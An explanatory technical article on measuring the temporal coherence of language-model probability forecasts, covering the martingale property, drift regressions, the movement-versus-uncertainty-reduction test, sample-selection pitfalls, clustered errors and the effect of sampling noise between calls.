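# Testing language-model forecasters for coherence over time

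## What it means for a forecaster's probabilities to cohere over time

A forecaster is temporally coherent if its successive probabilities for an event fit together as rational updates as information grows. The forecaster could be a weather service that updates Saturday's chance of rain each day, an election model, or a person who keeps revising a guess. Researchers now also test language models for temporal coherence. These are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, and they will give a probability for almost any future event as often as someone asks.

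In one example from *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), four language models estimated the probability that Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, would raise interest rates in September 2026. They gave estimates for a series of dates two days apart, each time using search results collected on that date. All four probabilities drifted downward, while the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts on events, went up. The bank then raised the rate.

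As a made-up example, suppose that one model's answers on four dates were 0.48, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.35. *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (Lin, Sheng and Goel, 2021) calls such a sequence a probability path. The changes from one date to the next, here −0.04, −0.05 and −0.04, are revisions. Three falls in a row look suspicious. If one could see on the second date that more falls were likely, the forecast on that date was too high.

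### The martingale property

Lin and colleagues begin with a forecast of a 35% chance of rain one week from now. Nobody knows what tomorrow's forecast for that same day will be, but on average it has to be 35%. A forecaster who expected a higher figure tomorrow would already have a reason to raise today's.

Write $p_t$ for the forecast at date $t$, and $I_t$ for the information set, meaning everything the forecast rests on at that date. Then

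$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = p_t .$$

The left side is the average of the possible next forecasts, each weighted by its probability given $I_t$. A sequence that satisfies this equation is a martingale, and the equation is called the martingale property.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance today and knows that tomorrow's news will move the forecast to either 80% or 40%. If $g$ is the forecaster's probability that it will rise to 80%, the expected forecast tomorrow is $0.8g + 0.4(1-g)$, which equals 0.6 only when $g$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 0.7, the expected forecast is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$, so today's forecast should be 68%. The forecaster could have corrected the 60% before any news came out.

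*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes the property as a rational agent's inability to predict the direction of its next update. This is slightly too strong, because the equation requires only that the average update be zero. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of the next 30 days, the forecast that it will happen in that period should be 26%. There is a 99% chance that it doesn't happen tomorrow and the forecast falls to 25.3%, so the forecaster can be almost sure of a small fall. The property still holds, because the 1% chance of a jump to 100% exactly offsets the likely fall on average.

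A single path of forecasts therefore proves little. The quiet-day explanation doesn't fit the Norges Bank question well, because the bank made its decision on a fixed date, but a run of soft inflation figures could have caused the same slide in a coherent forecaster's probabilities. The similar slides in four models' forecasts also don't count as four separate pieces of evidence, because all four models used the same search results. Testers have to average over many questions.

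The reason that rational forecasts form a martingale takes one line. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that a rational forecast is $p_t = E[Y \mid I_t]$. Then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \,\big|\, I_t\big] = E[Y \mid I_t] = p_t .$$

The middle step needs $I_{t+1}$ to contain everything in $I_t$, so the forecaster may gain information but not lose it. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, trace this construction to Joseph Doob and add that the target must stay fixed while the data change. Daily forecasts for one particular Saturday should therefore form a martingale, but daily forecasts of "tomorrow's weather" need not, because their target changes each day. A martingale's revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so past falls do not help predict the average value of the next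 revision.

The martingale property doesn't determine how large the revisions should be. Lin and colleagues plotted week-ahead rain forecasts for Australian cities, choosing those that started near 35%. The average stayed near 35% on every later day, in summer and in winter. Individual summer paths swung widely, while winter paths hardly moved until just before the forecast date. A forecast that never moves also satisfies the property. Judging whether a path moves too much requires a second property, which compares its squared revisions with the uncertainty they remove.

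### A language model as a forecaster

A human forecaster carries yesterday's reasoning into today. A language model normally does not. Each query is a stateless call, meaning that nothing passes from one query to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. This makes it convenient to treat the forecaster as a mathematical function. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) writes it as a function from a question and some evidence to a probability, and Tao and colleagues add memory. With the remaining inputs spelled out, it is

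$$p_t = f_v(q,\, d_t,\, E_t,\, M_{t-1},\, \varepsilon_t).$$

- $q$ is the question, together with the rules that decide what will count as a yes.
- $d_t$ is the stated date. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, replay past events to models and give a forecast date with the instruction "treat this as today".
- $E_t$ is the evidence in the prompt. It usually comes from retrieval: a search tool finds documents and the software places them, or extracts from them, in front of the model.
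- $M_{t-1}$ is the memory, such as the earlier forecast and a page of notes. In *Forecast-Dojo* the model keeps a notebook of dated facts, and the prompt warns that anything it fails to record "is lost". Memory is optional, and without it the model meets the question afresh on each date.
- $v$ is the model version. It fixes what the model learned in training, and hence its knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the four models in *ForecastGym*, the reported cutoff is March 2026, so anything it could use about that September had to come through retrieval.
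- $\varepsilon_t$ is a random draw. Models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce 0.44 once and 0.39 the next time.

In a clean test of coherence, only the date, the evidence and the memory the model builds from them should change. The wording of the question, the instructions, the search tool and the model version should stay the same. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, or the tester rewords the question, the forecast may change for reasons unrelated to the news. Random sampling also adds unwanted variation on every call, which the tester can reduce by asking several times on each date and averaging the answers.

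A test must also meet the condition that no information disappears between forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the best forecast given everything published by a date from the best forecast given what the model read, plus its notes. The published record only grows, but the evidence available to the model can shrink. Suppose that Monday's search turns up an article that justifies 80%, Wednesday's search misses it, and the model has no notes. Wednesday's answer falls back to 50%. Each answer may be the best possible one for its own prompt, yet anyone who knew that Wednesday's search would miss the article could have predicted the fall. A tester can restore the condition by showing the model all earlier evidence again or by passing its notes forward, though passing notes forward also tests the model's note-taking.

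*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), counts a forecast as admissible only if it rests on information available before the forecast date. Later information can leak in through search results, or through training data if the model's knowledge cutoff falls after the event. A model with access to the outcome can give steady probabilities near 0 or 1 whether or not it updates well on new evidence.

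Testers usually also withhold the prediction-market price, because a model that saw it could copy it. A contract on a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so one can read a price of 37 cents as a probability of 37%. For questions with several possible answers, *Forecast-Dojo* rescales the prices to sum to one. With the price hidden, the market provides an independent probability path for the same event, although its traders may know things that the model's search tool never finds.

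A forecaster's revisions are incoherent if its own earlier forecasts and evidence would have been enough to predict them. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) compared GPT 5.5's probabilities for Nepal's next prime minister with those on Polymarket. The model's probabilities moved with the market's, but a little later, which they attributed to a news archive that was less fresh and lacked social media posts. Someone watching Polymarket could therefore have predicted some of the model's revisions, but that does not make the model incoherent, because the market price was never part of its evidence.

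### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

The outcome $Y$ does not appear in the martingale equation, which relates one forecast to the next. A tester can collect many pairs of successive forecasts, group them by where they started, and check whether the average revision in each group is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) states the property for language models in just this form, as an expected change in belief of zero for every starting value, and its title calls the resulting measure "unsupervised" because it needs no correct answers. Two dates are enough to produce data, even for a question that will stay open until 2050. (Whether the answers to related questions agree at a single moment, for instance an event and its negation, is a separate check.)

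Measuring accuracy requires outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is $r$, the expected score is $(p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$, which is lowest at $p=r$, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. For questions with several options, the score is often the sum of the squared errors over all options. *Forecast-Dojo* uses this version, which ranges from 0 to 2 and gives a 50–50 answer to a yes/no question a score of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

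Calibration is narrower than accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster that knows very little can still be calibrated by giving every question the overall frequency of yes answers. Such a forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. Tao and colleagues found that the average of their four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution.

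Coherence is closely related to calibration. Calibration requires the outcomes that follow forecasts of 70% to average 0.7. Replacing the outcome with tomorrow's forecast gives the martingale property, which requires tomorrow's forecasts to average 0.7 when today's are 70%. Foster and Stine use the word "calibrated" for this relation between earlier and later forecasts. But a forecaster can be coherent or calibrated without being both. The invented forecasters below each answer the same large set of questions on Monday and again on Tuesday. Half of the events eventually happen, and events forecast at 80% or 20% happen at those rates.

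| Monday's answer | Tuesday's answer | Calibrated on each day? | Revisions predictable? | Brier score, Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% or 20% | yes | no | 0.25, 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | yes | no | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | no | no | 0.41, 0.41 |
| 80% or 20% | 50% | yes | yes | 0.16, 0.25 |

The forecaster that drops back from 80% or 20% to 50% has the lost-article problem described above. Its forecasts are calibrated on each day, so only comparing the two days reveals the problem. The forecaster that always answers 90% scores worst but passes the coherence test, because its forecast never changes.

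A forecaster that gives a 90% chance to each of a set of events, only half of which happen, passes the test only as long as it ignores the news. Suppose it reads a report on each event that is right four times in five, and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence. A favourable report raises its forecast from 90% to 97%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 69%. By its own beliefs, a favourable report has a 74% chance, so the average of the two possible forecasts is still 90%, as the martingale property requires. But because only half of the events happen, favourable and unfavourable reports are equally common, and a tester who averages over the questions sees the forecasts fall to about 83%. The forecasts drift because the first one was wrong, even though every update was correct. The martingale property averages over what the forecaster believes might happen,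 while a tester averages over what did happen, and the two averages agree only if the forecaster's beliefs are right on average. Predictable drift in real data can therefore come from bad updating or from a bad first forecast, and the average revision alone does not show which.

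## How drift and excess volatility are measured

A tester usually starts with a batch of probability paths, one for each question. The tester first checks whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the revisions from the earlier forecasts, and then whether the revisions were too large for what the forecaster learned. Both checks take a few lines of algebra. It is harder to decide which questions belong in the batch and how much independent evidence they provide.

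### Regressing revisions on earlier forecasts

The martingale property requires an average revision of zero whatever the earlier forecast was. The usual check fits a straight line to the data,

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = a + b\,p_t + e_t ,$$

where each question contributes a pair of successive forecasts and $e_t$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. For a coherent forecaster, $a$ and $b$ are both zero apart from chance. A negative slope $b$ means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise. A positive slope means that forecasts tend to move further towards 0 or 1, which happens when a forecaster takes in news too slowly and has to catch up later. The forecaster that answers 80% or 20% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday has revisions of −0.3 and +0.3, so the fitted line has $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. The measure in *Martingale Score* is a slope of this kind.

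The slope can miss patterns in the revisions. If every forecast falls by five points, the slope is zero and only the intercept shows the drift. The slope and the intercept are both zero if a test has equal numbers of forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and on average those at 0.1 and 0.9 rise by five points while those at 0.5 fall by ten. The tester then sees the pattern only by averaging the revisions separately at each starting level. Foster and Stine also plot later forecasts against earlier ones, where the points should cluster along the diagonal, and regress revisions on several earlier forecasts at once, where all the coefficients should be zero.

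With three or more dates, a tester can also check whether one revision helps to predict the next:

$$E\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)(p_t-p_{t-1})\big] = 0 .$$

A positive value means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as they would if a model took three articles to make the full update that the first one justified. A negative value means that the forecaster tends to overshoot and then reverse.

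Standard tests for correlation over time can give badly wrong results because many assume that all revisions have the same spread. Forecasts near 0 or 1 usually move very little, while forecasts near the middle can move a lot. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) simulated batches of 100 paths from a perfectly coherent forecaster. A plain correlation test wrongly found a fault in 67% of the batches, and two common tests that pool several past revisions did so in all of them. A regression whose standard errors allow for unequal spread mostly solved the problem. Random variation between calls to a language model causes a separate problem. An answer that happens to come out high adds a rise before it and a fall after it, which produces a negative slope and a negative correlation even when there is no fault in updating.

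### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin judge the size of revisions by comparing a path's movement with its uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. The uncertainty of a forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, and uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty from the start of the path to the end. For a coherent forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

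The derivation begins with a single step. Subtract the uncertainty reduction from the squared revision and simplify:

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - \big[p_t(1-p_t) - p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big] = (2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}) .$$

The $p_{t+1}^2$ terms cancel, which is why the right side is so simple. At date $t$ the factor $2p_t - 1$ is already a known number, and by the martingale property the expected value of $p_t - p_{t+1}$ is zero. The expected difference for the step is therefore zero, and adding up the steps gives

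$$E[\text{movement}] = E[\text{uncertainty reduction}]$$

between any two dates.

The proof doesn't use the outcome, so the equality also holds for a question that is still open when the test ends. The tester compares the movement so far with the uncertainty removed so far. Once a question has resolved, its final forecast is 0 or 1, so no uncertainty remains and the expected movement over the whole path is $p_0(1-p_0)$. Foster and Stine derive the same total from the fact that a martingale's revisions are uncorrelated, which means the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the outcome. They call a larger total excess volatility.

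Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with someone who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

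Testers need to square each change in probability before adding them up. A coherent forecaster's absolute changes can add up to any total if its probability moves in enough tiny steps, so testers would have nothing to compare that total with.

The right side of the one-step formula can also be read as the profit from a bet. A trader buys or sells a contract on the event at the forecaster's current probability and closes the position at the next one. If the forecasts form a martingale, no rule for choosing the bets makes money on average. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is the profit of a trader who sells when the forecast is above one half and buys when it is below, with larger stakes the further the forecast is from one half. The correlation of successive revisions is the average profit from betting that the last revision will continue. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025), a statistics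 paper on beliefs that change over time, also models the testing of those beliefs as betting.

The movement comparison amounts to a bet that forecasts will return to one half, so it cannot detect drift in steps that start there. When $p_t = 0.5$, the factor $2p_t - 1$ is zero, and the step contributes nothing wherever the forecast moves next. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a batch in which every forecast went from 50% to 75% would pass, although its drift is obvious. The regression would detect this drift because its intercept would pick up the average rise.

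For questions with several possible answers, the only change is to add up movement and uncertainty over all the options. For forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, the tester also needs the forecaster's variance, which an expected value doesn't determine the way a yes/no probability does. Without it, the tester can't tell whether repeated jumps in the expected value are incoherent, since they can be coherent if the forecaster thinks extreme values are possible.

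### Why one path proves nothing

Take the path 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 1, for a question that resolved Yes.

| Step | Squared revision | Uncertainty removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Whole path | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The forecaster moved about a third more than expected, but a coherent forecaster can produce this path fairly often. One such forecaster starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. From 0.7 it moves to 1 or 0.4, and from 0.4 to 0.8 or 0, again with equal chance. From 0.8 it moves to 1 four times in five and to 0 otherwise. The paths that begin by falling to 0.3 mirror those that begin by rising to 0.7. At every point the average next forecast equals the current one. The table below groups each path with its mirror image,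 which has the same movement.

| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 25% | 0.29 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0 | 5% | 0.93 |

The average movement is exactly 0.25. Half the paths settle early and move less than that, and the other half move more. The path with a movement of 0.33 would not, on its own, give a tester reason to doubt this forecaster, but an average of 0.33 over several hundred unrelated questions would be strong evidence of a fault.

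A single path can count against a forecaster only if it moves a great deal. A coherent forecaster starting from 0.5 can have a movement of 5 or more on at most 5% of its paths, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07 with a longer proof, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is near 1.31. No single path can show incoherence by moving too little. In their example, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If the forecast starts at 50% and no gaffe comes, it climbs to 100% in many tiny steps, and the total movement is close to zero.

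For a batch, the tester subtracts uncertainty reduction from squared revision at every step, averages the differences, and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Dividing the average squared revision by the average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that is easier to interpret. A ratio of 1.2 means the average squared revision is 20% larger than expected. The ratio should be computed from the two averages, because averaging the ratios of individual steps doesn't give 1 even for a coherent forecaster. On open questions, the average uncertainty reduction may be close to zero. The ratio can then be huge even if the forecaster is coherent, so the average difference is safer.

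Augenblick and Rabin computed the ratio for forecasts made by people, by an algorithm and by a market. It was 1.20 for 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events. Individual volunteers also seem to be consistent, since those who moved their estimates too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The ratio was 0.93 for a baseball website that calculates each team's chance of winning after every play, so its forecasts moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair it was 1.05, or 1.01 without the very small trades. An excess of around 20% in a language model would thus be normal for human volunteers but large for a busy market.

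An overall ratio near 1 can hide errors that offset each other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In a batch with both kinds of news, the extra movement from overreaction can cancel the missing movement from underreaction. The Betfair prices showed a similar pattern, with overreaction early in games and underreaction late. A tester should therefore also compute the ratio separately for different time periods and starting probabilities.

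Each test catches some faults better than others. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50% and receive a long series of signals, each right three times in four. The table gives the share of 100-path batches in which each test reported a fault. Chance alone should produce such a report in 5% of batches. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which Bayes' rule adds evidence to the earlier forecast.

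| Simulated forecaster | Movement against reduction | Correlation of successive revisions | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, with a correct first forecast | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gives each signal 1.2 times its proper weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives each signal 0.85 times its proper weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives the earlier forecast 0.95 times its proper weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
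| Gives the earlier forecast 1.2 times its proper weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Updates correctly but starts at 60% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

In the simulations, the movement test was best at detecting faulty updating but nearly useless for detecting a bad first forecast, which the average revision did reveal. Running both tests therefore helps to separate these two causes of drift. The simulated environment was simple, though, and Augenblick and Rabin note that the correlation test may do better on a forecaster who overreacts and corrects the mistake a day later.

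### Questions that drop out of the sample

Choosing questions badly, such as by including only those still unresolved, can make a coherent forecaster appear to drift. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 1% chance of happening per day for the next 30 days. A coherent forecaster initially gives each event a 26% chance of happening within that period. After 15 days, about 140 of the events have happened, and the forecasts for the other 860 have fallen to 14%. The average across all 1,000 questions is still 26%, because the 140 that happened are now at 100%.

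If the tester compares the first day with the fifteenth using only questions that are still open, the 140 questions that resolved Yes drop out, and every remaining forecast has fallen by 12 points. The regression then shows strong downward drift. In the movement comparison, the forecaster seems to move far too little, because the remaining paths have lost about 0.07 of uncertainty with a movement of only about 0.001. When the 140 questions are included, movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.089.

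The mistake is easy to make with questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. They can resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No until the deadline has passed, so removing resolved questions before then removes only those that resolved Yes. To avoid this, a tester keeps every question that was open on the first date and, on the later date, enters 1 for those that have resolved Yes and 0 for those that have resolved No. Questions that are still open keep their current forecast.

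Most of the volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data stopped updating once an event was settled, so the two economists added the outcome to the end of each path. Otherwise the ratio would have been 1.32 instead of 1.20. But if a forecaster's 70% events happen only half the time, adding outcomes produces too many final jumps to 0, and the paths will fail the test even if the forecaster updated properly on all the earlier news. That failure reflects poor calibration, so testers should also compute the result without the final jumps, on a sample that was fixed on the first date and ends before any question could resolve.

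Filters on later forecasts cause the same trouble. Suppose that forecasts of 80% move to 95% or 65% with equal chance, and the tester keeps only questions whose later forecast lies between 10% and 90%, because the rest are practically decided. All the remaining forecasts fell by 15 points. Picking questions that turned out to be controversial, or that attracted a lot of trading, is also risky, because forecasts on those questions probably moved more than usual. For the Betfair games, which can have several possible results, Augenblick and Rabin followed the result whose first odds were closest to even rather than the one with the most trading, since trading volume may be correlated with movement. A tester can safely sort or filter by anything known on the first date, including the first forecast.

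For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any set of dates, so a tester can ask for forecasts daily or weekly. Taking every other forecast from the path 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 1 leaves 0.5, 0.4, 1, which has a movement of 0.37 instead of 0.33, but the expected movement is 0.25 either way. The correlation of successive revisions does depend on spacing. An overreaction that takes three days to wear off looks like a reversal in weekly data but may look like a steady slide in daily data.

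### Shared news and sample size

Two hundred questions rarely provide two hundred independent pieces of evidence. One surprising inflation report can shift forecasts of several central banks' decisions, bond yields and exchange rates on the same afternoon, each in the direction a sensible forecaster would choose. If inflation was lower than anyone expected, a batch with many such questions will show a common drift that no one could have foreseen.

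Correlated revisions can make the error bars much wider. If questions come in groups of $m$ and revisions within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average revision is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent questions. With 200 questions in ten groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the average is only about as precise as one from 19 independent questions. A tester who treats the 200 questions as independent will often find drift where there is none.

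The remedy is to compute standard errors by group, which allows revisions within a group to be correlated in any way and treats only differences between groups as independent evidence. Revisions along one path should at least share a group, because a faulty forecaster may err in the same direction for weeks and revisions measured over overlapping periods partly count the same change twice. Questions about whether one event will happen by March, June or September also belong together. Augenblick and Rabin grouped their data on volunteers both by person and by event, since everyone who forecast an event saw the same news. When several language models answer the same questions from the same search results, a tester should also group their answers by question.

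The number of questions a test needs depends on what the tester wants to detect. Suppose revisions typically vary by 10 points and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 2 points. The test then needs about 200 independent questions, or about 2,000 if the questions come in the groups of 20 described above.

The number of forecasts is a poor guide to whether a batch is large enough for the movement test. A batch may contain thousands of tiny daily declines and none of the rare jumps that would balance them, and an ordinary test of the average will then reject a coherent forecaster with great confidence. After simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of revisions, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement across the batch is at least 3. Resolved questions that start at 50% contribute an average of 0.25 each, so twelve are enough. Those that start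 at 5% contribute less than 0.05 each, so more than 60 are needed. Open questions can require far more data. A revision from 10% to 12% has a movement of 0.0004, so it would take 7,500 revisions of that size to reach 3. Even above the threshold, the test can be unreliable for small batches when the evidence is very strong. With thirty paths that started at 50% and signals that were right 95% of the time, it wrongly rejected a coherent forecaster in 15% of simulated batches, compared with 5% for a hundred paths.

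### What passing and failing mean

The forecaster that always answers 90% also passes the movement test while the questions are open, since its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. It can fail only once the outcomes are known. If half of the events happen, the squared final change is 0.01 for those events and 0.81 for the others, an average of 0.41, while the expected movement from 90% is 0.09.

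A constant forecast of 50% on the same events passes even then, although the forecaster knows nothing about any individual question, because its final jump always has a squared size of 0.25, exactly what the identity predicts. Augenblick and Rabin show more generally that a forecaster who ignores or never sees part of the evidence still satisfies the equality if they handle the rest properly. Passing the tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient for coherence with the available evidence. A flat path doesn't always mean that the forecaster neglected evidence. The winter rain forecasts of Lin and colleagues hardly moved because little news arrived until the last day. Telling neglect from a lack of news requires information beyond the path, such as the outcomes or the evidence itself.

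A failure is also hard to interpret. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) considers the best case for a tester who can observe only beliefs, in which the tester sees the exact beliefs of a very large group of identical people before and after they receive information. Molavi proves that even in this case, any pattern of later beliefs is compatible with Bayes' rule if the event is yes/no and the first belief is strictly between 0 and 1.

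In his example, everyone starts at 50%. Later, a quarter of the group is at 80% and everyone else is certain the event will happen, so the average belief has risen to 95%. Everyone could have updated correctly on the news they received, even though this looks like a gross violation of the martingale property. Suppose each person had expected a 31% chance of news that would justify 80%, a 25% chance of news that would justify certainty, and a 44% chance of news that would rule the event out. The average of those later beliefs, weighted by their chances, is about 50%, which matches the starting belief. In that case, people were wrong only about how often each kind of news would come, and the third kind never came.

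Molavi also proves that the martingale property becomes the exact test of Bayesian updating if people have correct beliefs about how often different signals occur. So a failed test is evidence against two assumptions taken together, that the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule and that it has accurate expectations about what it will learn. The forecaster whose 90% forecasts fall to 83% on average, because only half the events happen, meets the first assumption but not the second.

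The distinction often doesn't matter. People who rely on the forecasts can correct a predictable drift whatever its cause, and Foster and Stine offer a filter that smooths overly volatile forecasts and guarantees a smaller average squared error. The distinction matters when a tester wants to conclude that a model reasons badly, since the model may instead have a wrong picture of the world. In extreme cases, evidence from many questions makes that explanation less plausible. If the forecaster in Molavi's example faced twenty independent questions of the same kind, it would have put the chance of never receiving the third kind of news at about 1 in 100,000. For a drift of two or three points, a mildly mistaken view of the world is still a good explanation.

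Belief data can rule out Bayesian updating without any such assumption in one case, when a forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 and later changes it. No evidence can justify such a change. A language model that answers 0% on Monday and 5% on Thursday is therefore not updating as a Bayesian would, unless it rounds to whole percentages and Monday's answer was rounded down from, say, 0.3%.

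## Random variation between calls to the same model

The same prompt can produce different probabilities on different calls, so a model's forecast can change between Monday and Thursday even when no news has arrived. The tests for drift and excess volatility include this change like any other revision. The resulting bias always looks like overreaction, and a short calculation gives its size.

### What noise does to the tests

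Write the answer on date $t$ as

$$x_t = p_t + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the underlying forecast and $\varepsilon_t$ is the sampling noise. The underlying forecast is the average answer the model would give over a very large number of calls with the same prompt, so the noise averages zero by definition. Call its variance $s^2$. If the calls are stateless, the noise on one date is independent of the noise on any other. The measured revision is then

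$$x_{t+1}-x_t = (p_{t+1}-p_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t .$$

Each answer's noise enters two revisions, first with a plus sign and then with a minus sign. All three biases come from this.

Suppose the underlying forecasts are coherent. The noise in each of the two answers adds $s^2$ to the expected squared revision, so expected movement rises by $2s^2$ per step. Noise also lowers measured uncertainty, $x(1-x)$, by $s^2$ on average. On an open path, this error is the same at both ends, so it cancels out of the uncertainty reduction. If the path ends with the outcome, which has no noise, the last revision gains only $s^2$, but the uncertainty reduction is also $s^2$ too small. In both cases, the expected gap between movement and uncertainty reduction grows by $2s^2$ for every step that starts from a noisy answer.

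If repeated calls vary with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.04, this noise adds an average of $2s^2 = 0.0032$ to the movement between consecutive forecasts. Over sixty daily queries, that comes to about 0.19. The average movement due to news over the question's life is at most 0.25, the uncertainty of a forecast that starts at 50%. An otherwise coherent model starting there would have a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction of about 1.8, compared with 1.20 for the human volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's data.

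The second bias affects the correlation between successive revisions. Noise in the middle answer shifts the revisions before and after it in opposite directions, so their expected product is $-s^2$ instead of zero. The measured correlation is −0.5 if no news arrives, and about −0.22 in the sixty-day example.

The regression of revisions on earlier forecasts goes wrong for a similar reason, because the noise in $x_t$ also enters the revision with a minus sign. The covariance between the earlier forecast and the revision is therefore $-s^2$, and the fitted slope is

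$$b = -\frac{s^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x_t)} .$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a slope of about −0.03 if the measured forecasts have a variance of 0.05. The bias is larger when the forecasts in a batch are closer together. If their variance is 0.01, meaning they typically lie ten percentage points from their average, the same noise gives a slope of −0.16.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Extra movement, 60 daily answers | Extra movement, 9 weekly answers | Slope at a variance of 0.05 |
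|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.008 |
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The weekly column covers roughly the same two months as the daily one. News justifies the same expected movement however often the tester asks, but noise adds a fixed amount of movement with each answer. If the ratio falls sharply when the tester keeps only one day in seven, that is a sign of noise, although an overreaction that wears off within a week has the same effect.

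Noise doesn't bias the average revision over the whole batch, because its errors cancel. If forecasts fall by five points on average, noise can't be the cause, except by ordinary chance. Noise also can't produce a positive slope or a ratio below 1, but it can hide them. A model that responds too slowly to news should move too little, but a few points of noise can raise its ratio back to 1. A pass on noisy data is therefore as hard to trust as a failure.

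The calculation assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, but Augenblick and Rabin point out that it has to shrink as a forecast approaches 0 or 1, since answers can't go beyond those limits. They added reporting errors to a simulated coherent forecaster who starts at 50% and sees twenty signals. When 95% of the reports around a true 50% fell within a band 20 points wide, the ratio was 1.084. Constant noise of that size, a standard deviation of about 0.05, would have raised it to about 1.4. The difference arose because the simulated forecasts soon moved close to 0 or 1, where the noise was small. Noise raises the ratio much more for questions whose forecasts stay near 50% for weeks.

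### How much answers vary

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, measured the variation between runs of AuditForecast, a complete forecasting system that makes a model calculate a base probability and then multiply the odds by a factor for each further piece of evidence. They ran it five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation across runs averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 0.10 on 94–96% of the questions. Every run did its own web searches, so these figures include differences in search results as well as sampling noise, but the required calculation probably makes the answers steadier than free-form judgement would.

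Less structured systems can vary more. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a model searches the web in several steps before it forecasts, and the prompt for market questions includes the market price. Across five runs per question, the standard deviation averaged 0.094 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.105 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the model also had to keep a running summary of the evidence with a current probability, these figures fell to 0.030 and 0.032. The summary slightly increased the variation for GPT-5.4. On one question, all five runs started at 50% but ended with a standard deviation of 0.20 because their searches found different evidence.

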